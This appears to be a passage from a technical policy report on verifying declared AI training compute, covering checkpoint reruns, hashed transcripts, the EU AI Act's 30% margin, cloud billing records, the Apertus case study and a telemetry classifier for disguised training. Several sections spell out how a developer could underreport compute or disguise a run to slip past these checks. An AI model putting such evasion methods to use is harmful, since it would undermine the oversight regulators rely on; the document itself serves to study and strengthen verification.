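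Without past pairs, an inspector would have to estimate the standard deviation of d by adding up the possible sources of error, a method that gave too low a figure for the uranium drums. If the true standard deviation were twice the estimate, a test designed to flag 5% of honest developers would flag about 20% of them.

A 2026 proposal would start an archive by having publicly funded computing clusters publish readings that AI chips already produce, such as power draw, clock speed, temperature and memory use, with labels stating what the chips were doing at the time. Leading AI companies have training runs of the right size but would probably not release the labels, and the individual researchers who would release them have no large runs. The archive would start with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, where the Swiss AI initiative trains an open model called Apertus.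 Participants could later add measurements taken outside the chips, such as network traffic or electromagnetic emissions.

The archive would primarily help researchers distinguish training from other uses of the chips. To estimate σ_I from it, they would also need labels with exact operation counts. Operators can forge the chip readings because they control software that the readings pass through, and a voluntary scheme would mostly attract participants whom nobody suspects. This matters less for estimating error variances, since inspectors should use only honest pairs for that anyway. A bigger problem is that errors measured on one Swiss cluster may not carry over to other chips or to a run ten times as large.

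### Rerunning part of the training

Re-execution, in which an inspector repeats part of the computation, is the closest equivalent to reweighing an item. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, using one batch of data. Repeating a step from the same starting weights, with the same data and settings, gives almost the same result. If the developer saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, an inspector can check any interval by rerunning the steps from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next.

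In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a scheme, based on this idea, for checking that developers follow rules on large training runs. It adapts proof of learning, a method published by Jia and colleagues in 2021 that lets developers show they trained a model they claim to own. In Shavit's version, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the settings and the checkpoints. The inspector selects pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector trains from the earlier checkpoint on the listed data and compares the result with the later one.

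Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. The results would also diverge even if the developer were honest, because of small differences in how the hardware performs calculations. Over a short segment this divergence is small, so the inspector can accept any result within a set tolerance. The tolerance plays the same role as the alarm threshold in the nuclear test, and a looser one makes forgery easier.

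Developers would not want to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit proposes that they first give the inspector only hashes of the transcript. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so the developer can't alter the transcript afterwards without the inspector noticing. The rerun takes place on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, and the inspector learns only whether the check succeeded.

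Shavit doesn't claim that the method is secure. Researchers have already fooled the original version of proof of learning, and an inspector faces a harder opponent than someone settling an ownership dispute does, because a developer who wants to hide a forbidden run knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to forge a false one than the run itself took.

A rerun does not count operations directly. It confirms the size of the model and the data in each step, which correspond to P and D in the architecture-based formula, and the inspector can calculate the compute from those. Each check passes or fails, so the statistics resemble the test of one container at a time more than the difference statistic. If a share p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with this probability:

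1 − (1 − p)^n

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this formula to show how few checks an inspector needs. After 300 checks without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, however many records there are. After 3,000 checks without a failure, that limit falls to 0.1%.

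Reruns therefore take little compute. If a developer divides a run into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original compute. Storage is a bigger burden. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model is about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would need 81 million gigabytes.

### Designs since Shavit

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying neural network training, reduces the storage by having the inspector draw the sample during the run. At the end of each epoch, which is one pass through the data, the developer commits to that epoch's checkpoints by publishing a hash. A random number that nobody could have known before the commitment then determines which segments the inspector will rerun, and the developer deletes the rest. This may save little storage for a large language model, because it may go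 through most of its data only about once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a variant with shorter windows. If the developer cannot produce the records for a selected step, it fails the check, and the inspector does not draw a replacement.

Other researchers have tried to remove the tolerance. Cankaya cites Verde, a 2025 system that fixes the order of calculations so that different Nvidia chips produce identical results. Much of the 2025 replay work that Cankaya surveys concerns inference, the use of a finished model, rather than training. In Cankaya's own design, the developer records everything that affects rounding, including the chip type, software versions, batch size and how the work was divided among chips. An inspector could then reproduce the result exactly, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference with a model of four billion parameters, which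 is small by current standards.

Cankaya also applies the independence condition to the inspector's equipment. The machine that does the rerun receives the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, so it can't copy that result. A simpler device then compares the two. At least three such systems, built from separately sourced parts and trusted by different parties, have to agree before any result leaves the building.

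Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the developer do the rerun. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and the model design, and during training it publishes hashes of intermediate results from every step. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proofs can also include a running total of FLOP used, which must stay below a limit the developer declared at the start.

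But all these records come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for computations that never took place. The design therefore has the auditor install a device that records hashes of the traffic between servers. These hashes provide the second, independent value that the paired test requires.

Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They cite a 2025 estimate that zero-knowledge proofs for training have an overhead factor of about 500,000, so they are claiming a very large improvement. That improvement depends partly on a proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement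 learning after pre-training, and runs spread over several data centres. It would have to cover all three before it could check many current declarations.

### What a rerun can and cannot reveal

A developer who underreports has no reason to report training that never happened. Every declared segment may be genuine and pass its check, while the missing compute lies in segments the developer left out. Reruns therefore expose an underreport only if the omission leaves a gap between declared segments.

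An inspector could often detect that a developer has left out part of a training run, because each segment has to start from the weights with which the previous one ended. If the developer removes the middle of the run, the weights on either side of the gap will not match. If the developer removes the beginning, they have to present partly trained weights as the initial weights. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate the initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short starting number, so that the inspector can generate them again. If the developer releases the final model, the inspector could detect a missing final part by comparing that model with the last declared checkpoint.

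Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three ways a developer could declare less compute than it used. If the model is larger than declared, its weights do not fit the committed design. If the developer runs extra steps, the network device registers more exchanges between servers than the declared number of steps would produce. If the developer uses extra data, checks fail at the steps that used it. A developer who used ten times the declared data would fail 90% of checks, so two checks would detect this with 99% probability. By the same reasoning, a run with 1.2 times the declared data would fail one check in six, and the inspector would need 17 checks to detect it with 95% probability.

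These numbers are small because an underreport that matters for a compute threshold affects many steps. Sampling is much worse at finding rare changes. In a run of a million steps, 1,000 checks would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single falsified step, but one step hardly changes the total.

None of this rules out other runs. The same chips may have trained a second model at other times, and rerunning segments of the first model's training would not reveal it. Shavit similarly notes that if companies voluntarily published hashes of their transcripts, the hashes would not prove that they had trained no other models.

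Shavit's answer is to inspect the chips as well. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, and the developer would have to produce a valid transcript for every hash that inspectors found. If q is the probability that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the run in question, the number of chips to inspect for a detection probability p is:

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

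Suppose the owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips carries out a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the run needs about 115,000 chip-days, or 3,800 chips for 30 days, which is 3.8% of the owner's chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one during the run, so q is about 3.6%. Inspectors would have to examine 63 chips every 30 days to have a 90% chance of detecting the run. Shavit's table gives 771 chips a year for this run, and only 60 a year for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, because a larger run involves more chips. The 90% detection probability applies only to runs of at least twice the stated size, since inspectors can't tell from a hash saved in the first half whether the developer continued past the limit.

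The scheme needs chips with secure logging software. Shavit notes that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. He also notes that some chips would need exemptions because they do other scientific work. Cankaya also doubts that verifying total training FLOP would be enough to stop covert development, and wants inspectors to have evidence that identifies each computation.

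## The European Union's check on paper: two estimates and a 30% margin

The checks in the previous section need access to a training run's records or hardware, and some need technology that nobody has built yet. The European Commission could start with a simpler check, because EU law already lets it ask developers for their compute figures and supporting documents.

### What a provider has to report

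The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the provider judges the estimate to be accurate to within 30% of the reported value. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example when training has not finished.

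The provider makes its first estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission, give the figure to two significant digits (such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and explain how it arrived at the figure. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track its compute use and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

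A provider that stays below the threshold, or claims to, therefore sends no notification. To check such a claim, the European Commission would have to ask for the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models keep, which it says covers both compute and energy consumption. Providers of open-source models below the threshold may be exempt from keeping this documentation. But an open model's parameter count is public, so the Commission would mainly need the number of training tokens to make a rough estimate.

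### What counts

Providers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular all compute that directly updated its parameters. Every operation counts the same, regardless of numerical precision. The Commission says the list of exclusions may change as the technology develops.

| Activity | Providers should include | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|---|
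| Training the model | Pre-training, fine-tuning and other work that updates the parameters | Recomputing activations to save memory |
| Synthetic data (training data that an AI model generates) | Generating data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments whose results the provider discards |
| Other models | Training any weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate, or a reward model that scores its answers |
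| Research and testing | | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something; safety tests and other evaluations |

These rules can move an honestly reported figure across the threshold. Suppose a provider trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, which takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula. The data include 1.2 trillion tokens of synthetic text from an existing model of the same size. The provider kept only the best tenth of that text, so the existing model generated 12 trillion tokens. Generating them took another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 operations per parameter for each token.

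If the provider keeps the synthetic data to itself, it has to count all of this, and the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the data are publicly accessible, it can leave out the compute used to generate them and report 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the model and the computation performed are the same.

How to count the discarded text is also open to argument. Samples that a provider generates and rejects count towards the total, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not. A provider that described the 10.8 trillion rejected tokens as failed experiments would arrive at a total of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. To dispute this, an inspector would have to find out why the provider rejected them, which hardware measurements cannot show.

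Experts also disagree about which compute should count. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because it is hard to tell which text in a data set is synthetic and which model produced it. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute behind all the combined weights counts, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

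If an inspector and a provider used different rules for this model, their values would differ by a factor of ten, even if both measured perfectly. The guidelines cannot fully settle such a dispute, because they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

### What the 30% margin allows

A provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold. With an error of up to 30% of that figure, the true value could be from 6.9 × 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^25. A provider could therefore use nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid the extra duties without breaking the accuracy rule. The report would then omit about 23% of the true compute, because the 30% is a share of the reported figure rather than the true one.

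The margin can also lead a provider to take on duties that the compute threshold did not require. For example, a provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP may have used only 9.8 × 10^24. For any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

A provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission and can't subtract 30% first, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. But the best estimate often depends on an assumption. For example, a provider that has not measured its utilisation might consider anything from 35% to 45% plausible. If the run comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40%, it comes to 9.6 × 10^24 at 35% and 1.24 × 10^25 at 45%. Even if the highest figure is correct, the lowest is within 30% of it. A provider that wants to avoid the threshold could therefore choose 35%, and the Commission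 would find it hard to prove that this was not the provider's best judgement.

To use the margin in the paired test, an inspector would also need to know how often an honest provider's error may exceed 30%, which the guidelines do not specify. The standard deviation of the provider's error is about 15% if honest estimates stay within the margin 95% of the time, but about 30% if the margin is the typical error.

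### Comparing two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose a way to check the reported figure. Each provider would estimate its compute twice, once from the chips it used and once from the model's parameters and training data. The authority would then compare the results. If they differed by more than a factor of ten, or did not fit other information from the provider, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. The authority could ask the provider to justify each estimate and to disclose the numbers behind it, such as chip-hours and token counts. It could also make its own estimate, using energy consumption to work out how long the hardware had run.

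The Commission's guidelines let providers choose either method, so providers do not have to make both estimates. The Commission could still ask for the missing information in individual cases.

Two honest estimates of a model's training compute can differ if they use different methods. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in a database run by the research organisation Epoch AI, all from developers that had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the two methods differed by no more than a factor of two. The larger spread in their own data suggests that a few of the 23 pairs differed by more than that.

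A tenfold gap is far outside this range. As a rough calculation, suppose that a factor of 1.4 is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. A test with a 5% false-alarm probability would then flag gaps above a factor of about 1.7. The tenfold limit is nearly seven standard deviations away, so it would almost never flag an honest provider by chance, but it would also miss most underreports that matter for the EU threshold.

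One reason to be lenient is that the two methods do not always count the same work. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations, but only about 10^11 to learn from the result. An estimate from the hardware would include both, while a simple estimate from the parameters and training examples would include only the learning and be about 540 times too low. The gap is usually much smaller for language models, but it may grow as developers spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on answers it generates itself.

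Erben and colleagues would decide whether a model is above the threshold by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. Combined with the tenfold limit, this would also let a provider hide a run above the threshold by falsifying only one estimate. Suppose a provider submits an honest hardware-based estimate of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a false architecture-based estimate of 3.2 × 10^24. They differ by a factor of 9.7, which is within the limit, and their geometric mean is just under 10^25, so a run three times the threshold would pass.

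An annex to the same study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower value. By the same kind of calculation, a run of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP could then pass. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice of mean changes the result by only about 1%. An alert official would probably question a ninefold gap anyway, but the formal rule would not require them to.

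### Both estimates come from the provider

The comparison works well for finding mistakes. For example, if a provider forgot to count repeated passes through its data, checking its figure against the chip-hours would reveal the error.

Deliberate underreporting is harder to find, because the provider supplies the numbers for both estimates and can adjust them until they match. Suppose a provider uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days at 40% utilisation. It reports 60 days at 32%, which gives 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and reports 48% of the true number of training tokens. The two estimates agree exactly, and 32% is an ordinary utilisation figure. If the provider also reports only as much electricity as the chips would have used in 60 days, the energy estimate agrees as well. The comparison fails the independence condition because all three values depend on the same company's honesty.

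Erben and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They add that even a real discrepancy would be hard to attribute to fraud, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They think comparing reports from several providers could make the check somewhat more reliable, but would not make it fully reliable.

The case for doing the check anyway is mostly practical. Developers already keep careful track of their chips because they are expensive, and the Commission can request the data under its existing powers. The check needs no new equipment and no access to a data centre. A dishonest provider would also have to keep more figures consistent with one another, and an employee or a later inspection could expose any false one. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers partly for this reason.

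The authority could make one further estimate without relying on the provider's records. Models trained with more compute tend to score better on standard tests, so an official could test a model and estimate from its scores how much compute it probably required. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But a high score might mean that the developer found a more efficient way to train, and a dishonest provider could train a model to do badly on the tests. The method can therefore help the authority decide which providers to question, but it is too imprecise to show that a particular figure is wrong.

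### Asking the cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These companies record what their customers use to bill them and monitor performance. Erben and colleagues suggest that an authority compare these records with the developer's declaration. If the cloud company and the developer are separate businesses, the records would be an independent source of data.

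The authority would need to know what kind of work a customer did and how much. Using tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them for long enough is a sign of a large training run. The authority could then apply the hardware-based formula, assuming a typical utilisation. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, rented for 60 days and running at 40% utilisation, could perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations that count towards training. A developer that had declared a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on these chips would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

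This explanation might be innocent, because the developer may also have used the chips for experiments or to run finished models for customers. Erben and colleagues therefore treat such a calculation as an upper limit on the size of a run. Records of data traffic within and between the chips could make the calculation more precise, but alone they would still give only an upper limit.

The legal problems are probably greater than the technical ones. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the authority to demand data from cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with countries such as the United States. A developer could evade the check by splitting its training between several cloud companies. The records are also weaker as independent evidence if the cloud company and the developer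 work closely together or belong to the same group.

As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. Honest developers could then support their figures with evidence they did not produce themselves. Developers with something to hide would presumably not take part, but their absence might attract attention if most others joined.

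### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The AI Office can now run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, as well as request documents and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model above the threshold, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

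The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the safety and security of models, including evaluations by outside experts. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright rules. The article mentions no questions about training compute.

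The AI Office's requests to providers may have touched on training compute indirectly. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which include compute. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The AI Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers, as Erben and colleagues had recommended.

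The Commission does not seem to have publicly checked or disputed a compute figure so far. This is weak evidence that it has never done so, because it has not named the companies it contacted and must keep business information confidential. According to Arab 48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

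If the Commission is not satisfied with a provider's answers, it can evaluate the model itself. But an evaluation mainly measures what a model can do, so the Commission would learn little about compute beyond the rough estimate from test scores described above.

California's SB 53 does not lead to a comparison of this kind either, since developers there need not publish a compute figure.

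## Hardware logs: chip-hours, utilisation and a run with published records

The chip-hours and token counts behind a provider's estimate come from records that its computers write automatically. An authority that asks for these records, not just the totals, can see when each job ran, how fast it ran and how often it failed. It still needs a utilisation figure to convert chip-hours into operations, and it has to decide how far to trust records that the developer's own software may have produced.

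### What a cluster records, and who controls it

A large training run consists of many separate jobs. A program called a scheduler assigns each job to a group of servers and logs when the job started and ended and which chips it used. An inspector can add up the run's chip-hours from this log. The training program keeps its own log of tokens processed and speed. The chips also produce readings such as power draw and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings from Nvidia's management software. It samples each one once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip.

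Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a developer that rents chips, which controls the programs it runs but not the operating system or hardware, and one that runs its own chips, which controls all the software. The table applies this distinction to the main records.

| Record | What it shows | Who controls it if the developer rents | Who controls it if the developer owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
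| Allocation and billing records | How many chips the developer had, and for how long | Cloud company | Developer |
| Job schedule | Which job ran on which chips | Whoever runs the scheduler | Developer |
| Training log | Tokens processed, speed, restarts | Developer | Developer |
| Chip readings | How busy each chip was and how much power it drew | Cloud company | Developer |

If a developer trains on its own chips, none of these records comes from an independent source.

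None of the nine readings counts operations either. One of them, "GPU utilization", measures the share of time in which the chip was running any program (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual type of AI chip). A chip can show 100% utilization while performing only 30% of the operations it could do at peak speed. An inspector who put the 100% into the hardware-based formula would overestimate the run's compute by a factor of more than three.

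A reading of how busy the chip's matrix-multiplication units are would come closer. Rahman and Tajdari mention it as a possible addition to their nine. But it would reflect all the operations the hardware performs, including any recomputation that the declared figure leaves out. There are more detailed profiling tools, but one they discuss makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long, which makes it impractical to leave on during a large run.

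### One run, calculated several ways

Apertus, the open model trained on the Swiss cluster Alps, has unusually complete public records. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they trained its larger, 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 chips. They put pre-training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third below the EU threshold, and publish the short program that produced this figure.

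They report that the main run used around 6 million chip-hours, but call this an underestimate because it leaves out loading the model's weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime. They also estimate that, on a system that was already working well, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is 8.8 million chip-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers the successor models trained on the same cluster, gives the chips' peak speed in the 16-bit number format as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

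The remaining input is utilisation. An inspector with no information about the run might assume 40%. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report a speed of 723 tokens per second per chip at full scale. At 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that speed equals 3.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 33% of the peak. The results below, except for the stated figure, are this report's own calculations from these inputs.

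| Method | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap from the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the developers | Detailed count of operations | 6.74 × 10^24 | |
| Architecture-based formula | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | −7% |
| Hardware-based formula | 6 million chip-hours, 33% | 7.0 × 10^24 | +4% |
| Hardware-based formula | 6 million chip-hours, 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 | +27% |
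| Hardware-based formula | 8.8 million chip-hours, 33% | 1.03 × 10^25 | +54% |
| Hardware-based formula | 8.8 million chip-hours, 40% | 1.26 × 10^25 | +87% |

The last two rows put an honest run above the EU threshold. In the earlier example of a single-run test, the alarm threshold was d = 0.37. With 6 million chip-hours and 40% utilisation, d is 0.24 and Apertus would pass that test. With 8.8 million chip-hours, d is 0.43 at 33% utilisation and 0.63 at 40%, so it would fail in both cases.

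The error in the row with 8.8 million chip-hours and 33% arises because the chips reach 33% utilisation only while training is running normally, but the chip-hours cover all 90 days, including time when it is not. Averaged over all 8.8 million chip-hours, utilisation would be 21%. An inspector has to know whether a utilisation figure covers only the productive hours or all of them, and use the matching number of hours.

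The 7% gap for the architecture-based formula has a different cause. The formula leaves out the operations that compare each token with the others in the same passage, while the developers' program includes them, and they make up about 7% of the total. The program also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use when it predicts the next token. Leaving those out would lower the stated figure by about 3.6%, so even a published, step-by-step count depends on a choice about which operations to include.

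These comparisons account for a larger share of the computation as passages get longer. Apertus used passages of 4,096 tokens for most of its training, but the last phase of Apertus 1.5 used 262,144. The speeds that Xu and colleagues report for the 70-billion-parameter model in that phase imply about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, more than three times what the simple formula gives. The phase was too short to affect the total much, but the formula could greatly underestimate compute for a developer that trained mainly on very long texts.

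The 4% gap is the smallest in the table but also the least informative. The comparison uses the developers' own FLOP per token to calculate utilisation, so FLOP per token cancels out. The row shows only that 6 million chip-hours at 723 tokens per second per chip come to 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion declared.

The energy figure is not an independent measurement either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh) by assuming that each chip module drew 560 watts for the 90 days, not from a meter reading, which would have been independent. Dividing their estimate by 560 watts therefore just gives back the 8.8 million chip-hours. At the same wattage, the 6 million logged chip-hours would have given 3.4 GWh.

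Every number in this comparison comes from the developers, who are publicly funded and have no obvious reason to understate their compute. The comparison gives an idea of how far apart honestly reported figures for one run can be, but a single run is far too little evidence for setting an alarm threshold. It also cannot show whether a less open developer is telling the truth.

### Which chip-hours belong to the run

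Large training runs stop often because chips and servers fail, jobs reach their time limits, and other users need the machine. Xu and colleagues publish the number of job segments in each phase of Apertus 1.5, the hours they took and the speed. The larger model's second stage had 65 segments.

If all the logged hours were productive, multiplying them by the reported speed would give the number of tokens processed. The table makes this comparison for the main stages, using chip-hours and implied tokens calculated for this report.

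| Model and stage | Segments | Chip-hours | Tokens implied by hours and speed | Tokens reported | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, stage 1 | 11 | 45,000 | 0.89 trillion | 0.81 trillion | 1.1 |
| 8 billion, stage 2 | 19 | 159,000 | 2.80 trillion | 2.80 trillion | 1.0 |
| 8 billion, stage 3 | 5 | 22,000 | 0.42 trillion | 0.40 trillion | 1.1 |
| 70 billion, stage 1 | 21 | 324,000 | 0.83 trillion | 0.40 trillion | 2.1 |
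| 70 billion, stage 2 | 65 | 948,000 | 1.92 trillion | 1.21 trillion | 1.6 |
| 70 billion, stage 3 | 15 | 231,000 | 0.36 trillion | 0.40 trillion | 0.9 |

For the smaller model, the compute estimates from hours and from tokens agree closely. For the larger one, an inspector who relied on hours and speed would overestimate the compute for all three stages combined by about 55%, and for the first stage by a factor of two. Xu and colleagues say that the larger model progressed roughly 30% more slowly than the reported speeds suggest, and they attribute this to starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures. The figures in the table imply a loss of about 35%.

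The ratio of 0.9 in the last row means that the model processed more tokens than the reported speed would allow. That speed is an average over only the longest segment of each stage, so other segments in stage 3 must have been faster. An inspector would need the logs of all the segments, because the longest one can be faster or slower than the stage's average.

Failures also make the chips repeat work. In the first Apertus run, each training step covered 16.8 million tokens, and the developers saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. After a failure, the run resumes from the last checkpoint, so it loses 12 minutes of work on average. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that failures came every few hours. If they came every four hours, about 5% of the operations were repeats that added nothing to the token count.

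Sharing a cluster causes larger discrepancies. Alps serves many research groups, and for about two weeks during the Apertus 1.5 project, another group needed the whole machine for its work, while training continued on nights and weekends. The developers' reserved chips also ran related projects and preparatory work. Xu and colleagues report that the project received an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, while the logged segments of the main training phases total about 2 million. An inspector who knew only the allocation would start with an estimate about 4.5 times too high for those phases.

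Probably only some of the other 7 million chip-hours belong in a legal declaration. Under EU rules, for instance, post-training counts but evaluating the finished model does not. An inspector would have to sort the hours by purpose, relying largely on the names and descriptions the developer gave its jobs.

### Peak speed depends on the number format

Chips calculate faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. On the generation of Nvidia chips in Alps, peak speed with 8-bit numbers is about twice that with 16-bit numbers. Under EU rules an operation counts the same in either format, so an inspector has to know which one the developer used.

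Apertus's developers began using 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation after training their smaller model on about 8 trillion tokens. Training speed rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second per chip. The model's prediction error later increased, so they switched back after another 300 billion tokens.

Utilisation, calculated from their published program, was about 36% of the 16-bit peak before the switch. Afterwards it was 46% of the 16-bit peak, or 23% of the 8-bit peak. Either of the later figures gives the correct compute if it is multiplied by the matching peak speed, but an inspector who multiplied 46% by the 8-bit peak would get twice the true compute.

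Chips may also be unable to reach their nominal peak speed in practice. Xu and colleagues note that this is the case at the Swiss centre, which limits each chip module to 660 watts. Utilisation measured against the nominal peak therefore understates how well the run used the speed available. This doesn't distort the compute estimate if the inspector also uses the nominal peak in the formula. But using a typical utilisation figure from another cluster can cause an error, because the chips there may run without such a limit.

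### Utilisation

Once an inspector knows the productive chip-hours and the number format, utilisation is usually the least certain factor. For the main stages of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues report utilisation of 27% to 30% for the smaller model and 20% to 33% for the larger one. In the final phases, which used very long passages, the reported speeds correspond to utilisation of only 17% or 18%. The main-stage figures are in the lower part of the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give for language models. All these runs took place on one publicly funded cluster, and a commercial developer with different chips and networks might achieve considerably higher utilisation.

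The larger model's figures for its three main stages have a standard deviation of about 25% of their average. This is a large spread for the same model, chips and team, although the low figure for stage 3 probably exaggerates it for the reason given above. An inspector who measured utilisation correctly in the first stage and applied it to the whole run would have made a large error.

For the first Apertus run, which used 6 million chip-hours, a difference of five percentage points in utilisation changes the calculated compute by 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of the stated total. The proportional effect is larger when utilisation is low. Raising the utilisation estimate from 20% to 25% increases the calculated compute by a quarter, while raising it from 50% to 55% increases it by a tenth.

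The inspector also needs a utilisation figure that does not come from the developer's token count, so that the check is independent. Running the developer's training program on a few chips and measuring its speed would give a figure, but it would be too high for a large cluster, where chips spend more time exchanging results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus on 32 to 4,096 chips and found that efficiency fell to 80% at the largest size. A test on 32 chips would therefore have shown a utilisation of about 41% instead of 33%, leading the inspector to overestimate the run's compute by a quarter.

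The inspector could correct for this by testing at several sizes, but those tests would measure the system at its best. Early in the Apertus run, slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's driver made training speed vary widely. A test done after the developers had fixed these problems would not show how fast the earlier training went.

### Telling training from other work

Chip readings could help sort chip-hours, because training and other work leave different traces in them. Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, about 117 chip-hours in total. The runs included ordinary training, training disguised by the researchers, the use of finished models, and work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulations and video processing. They then trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from everything else.

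This classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. The hardest disguised training was designed by someone who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When that kind of disguise was not in its training data, the classifier was right only 43% to 87% of the time. After the researchers added examples of a disguise to the training data, it recognised that disguise every time. It also identified at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. This result is more relevant to large runs, but the experiments used at most eight chips at once, while a large run uses thousands.

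Rahman and Tajdari give a false-positive rate of about 3% for half-minute samples. In a data centre with 10,000 chips serving customers, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 chips in a typical half-minute. An inspector would have to look for chips that were flagged repeatedly.

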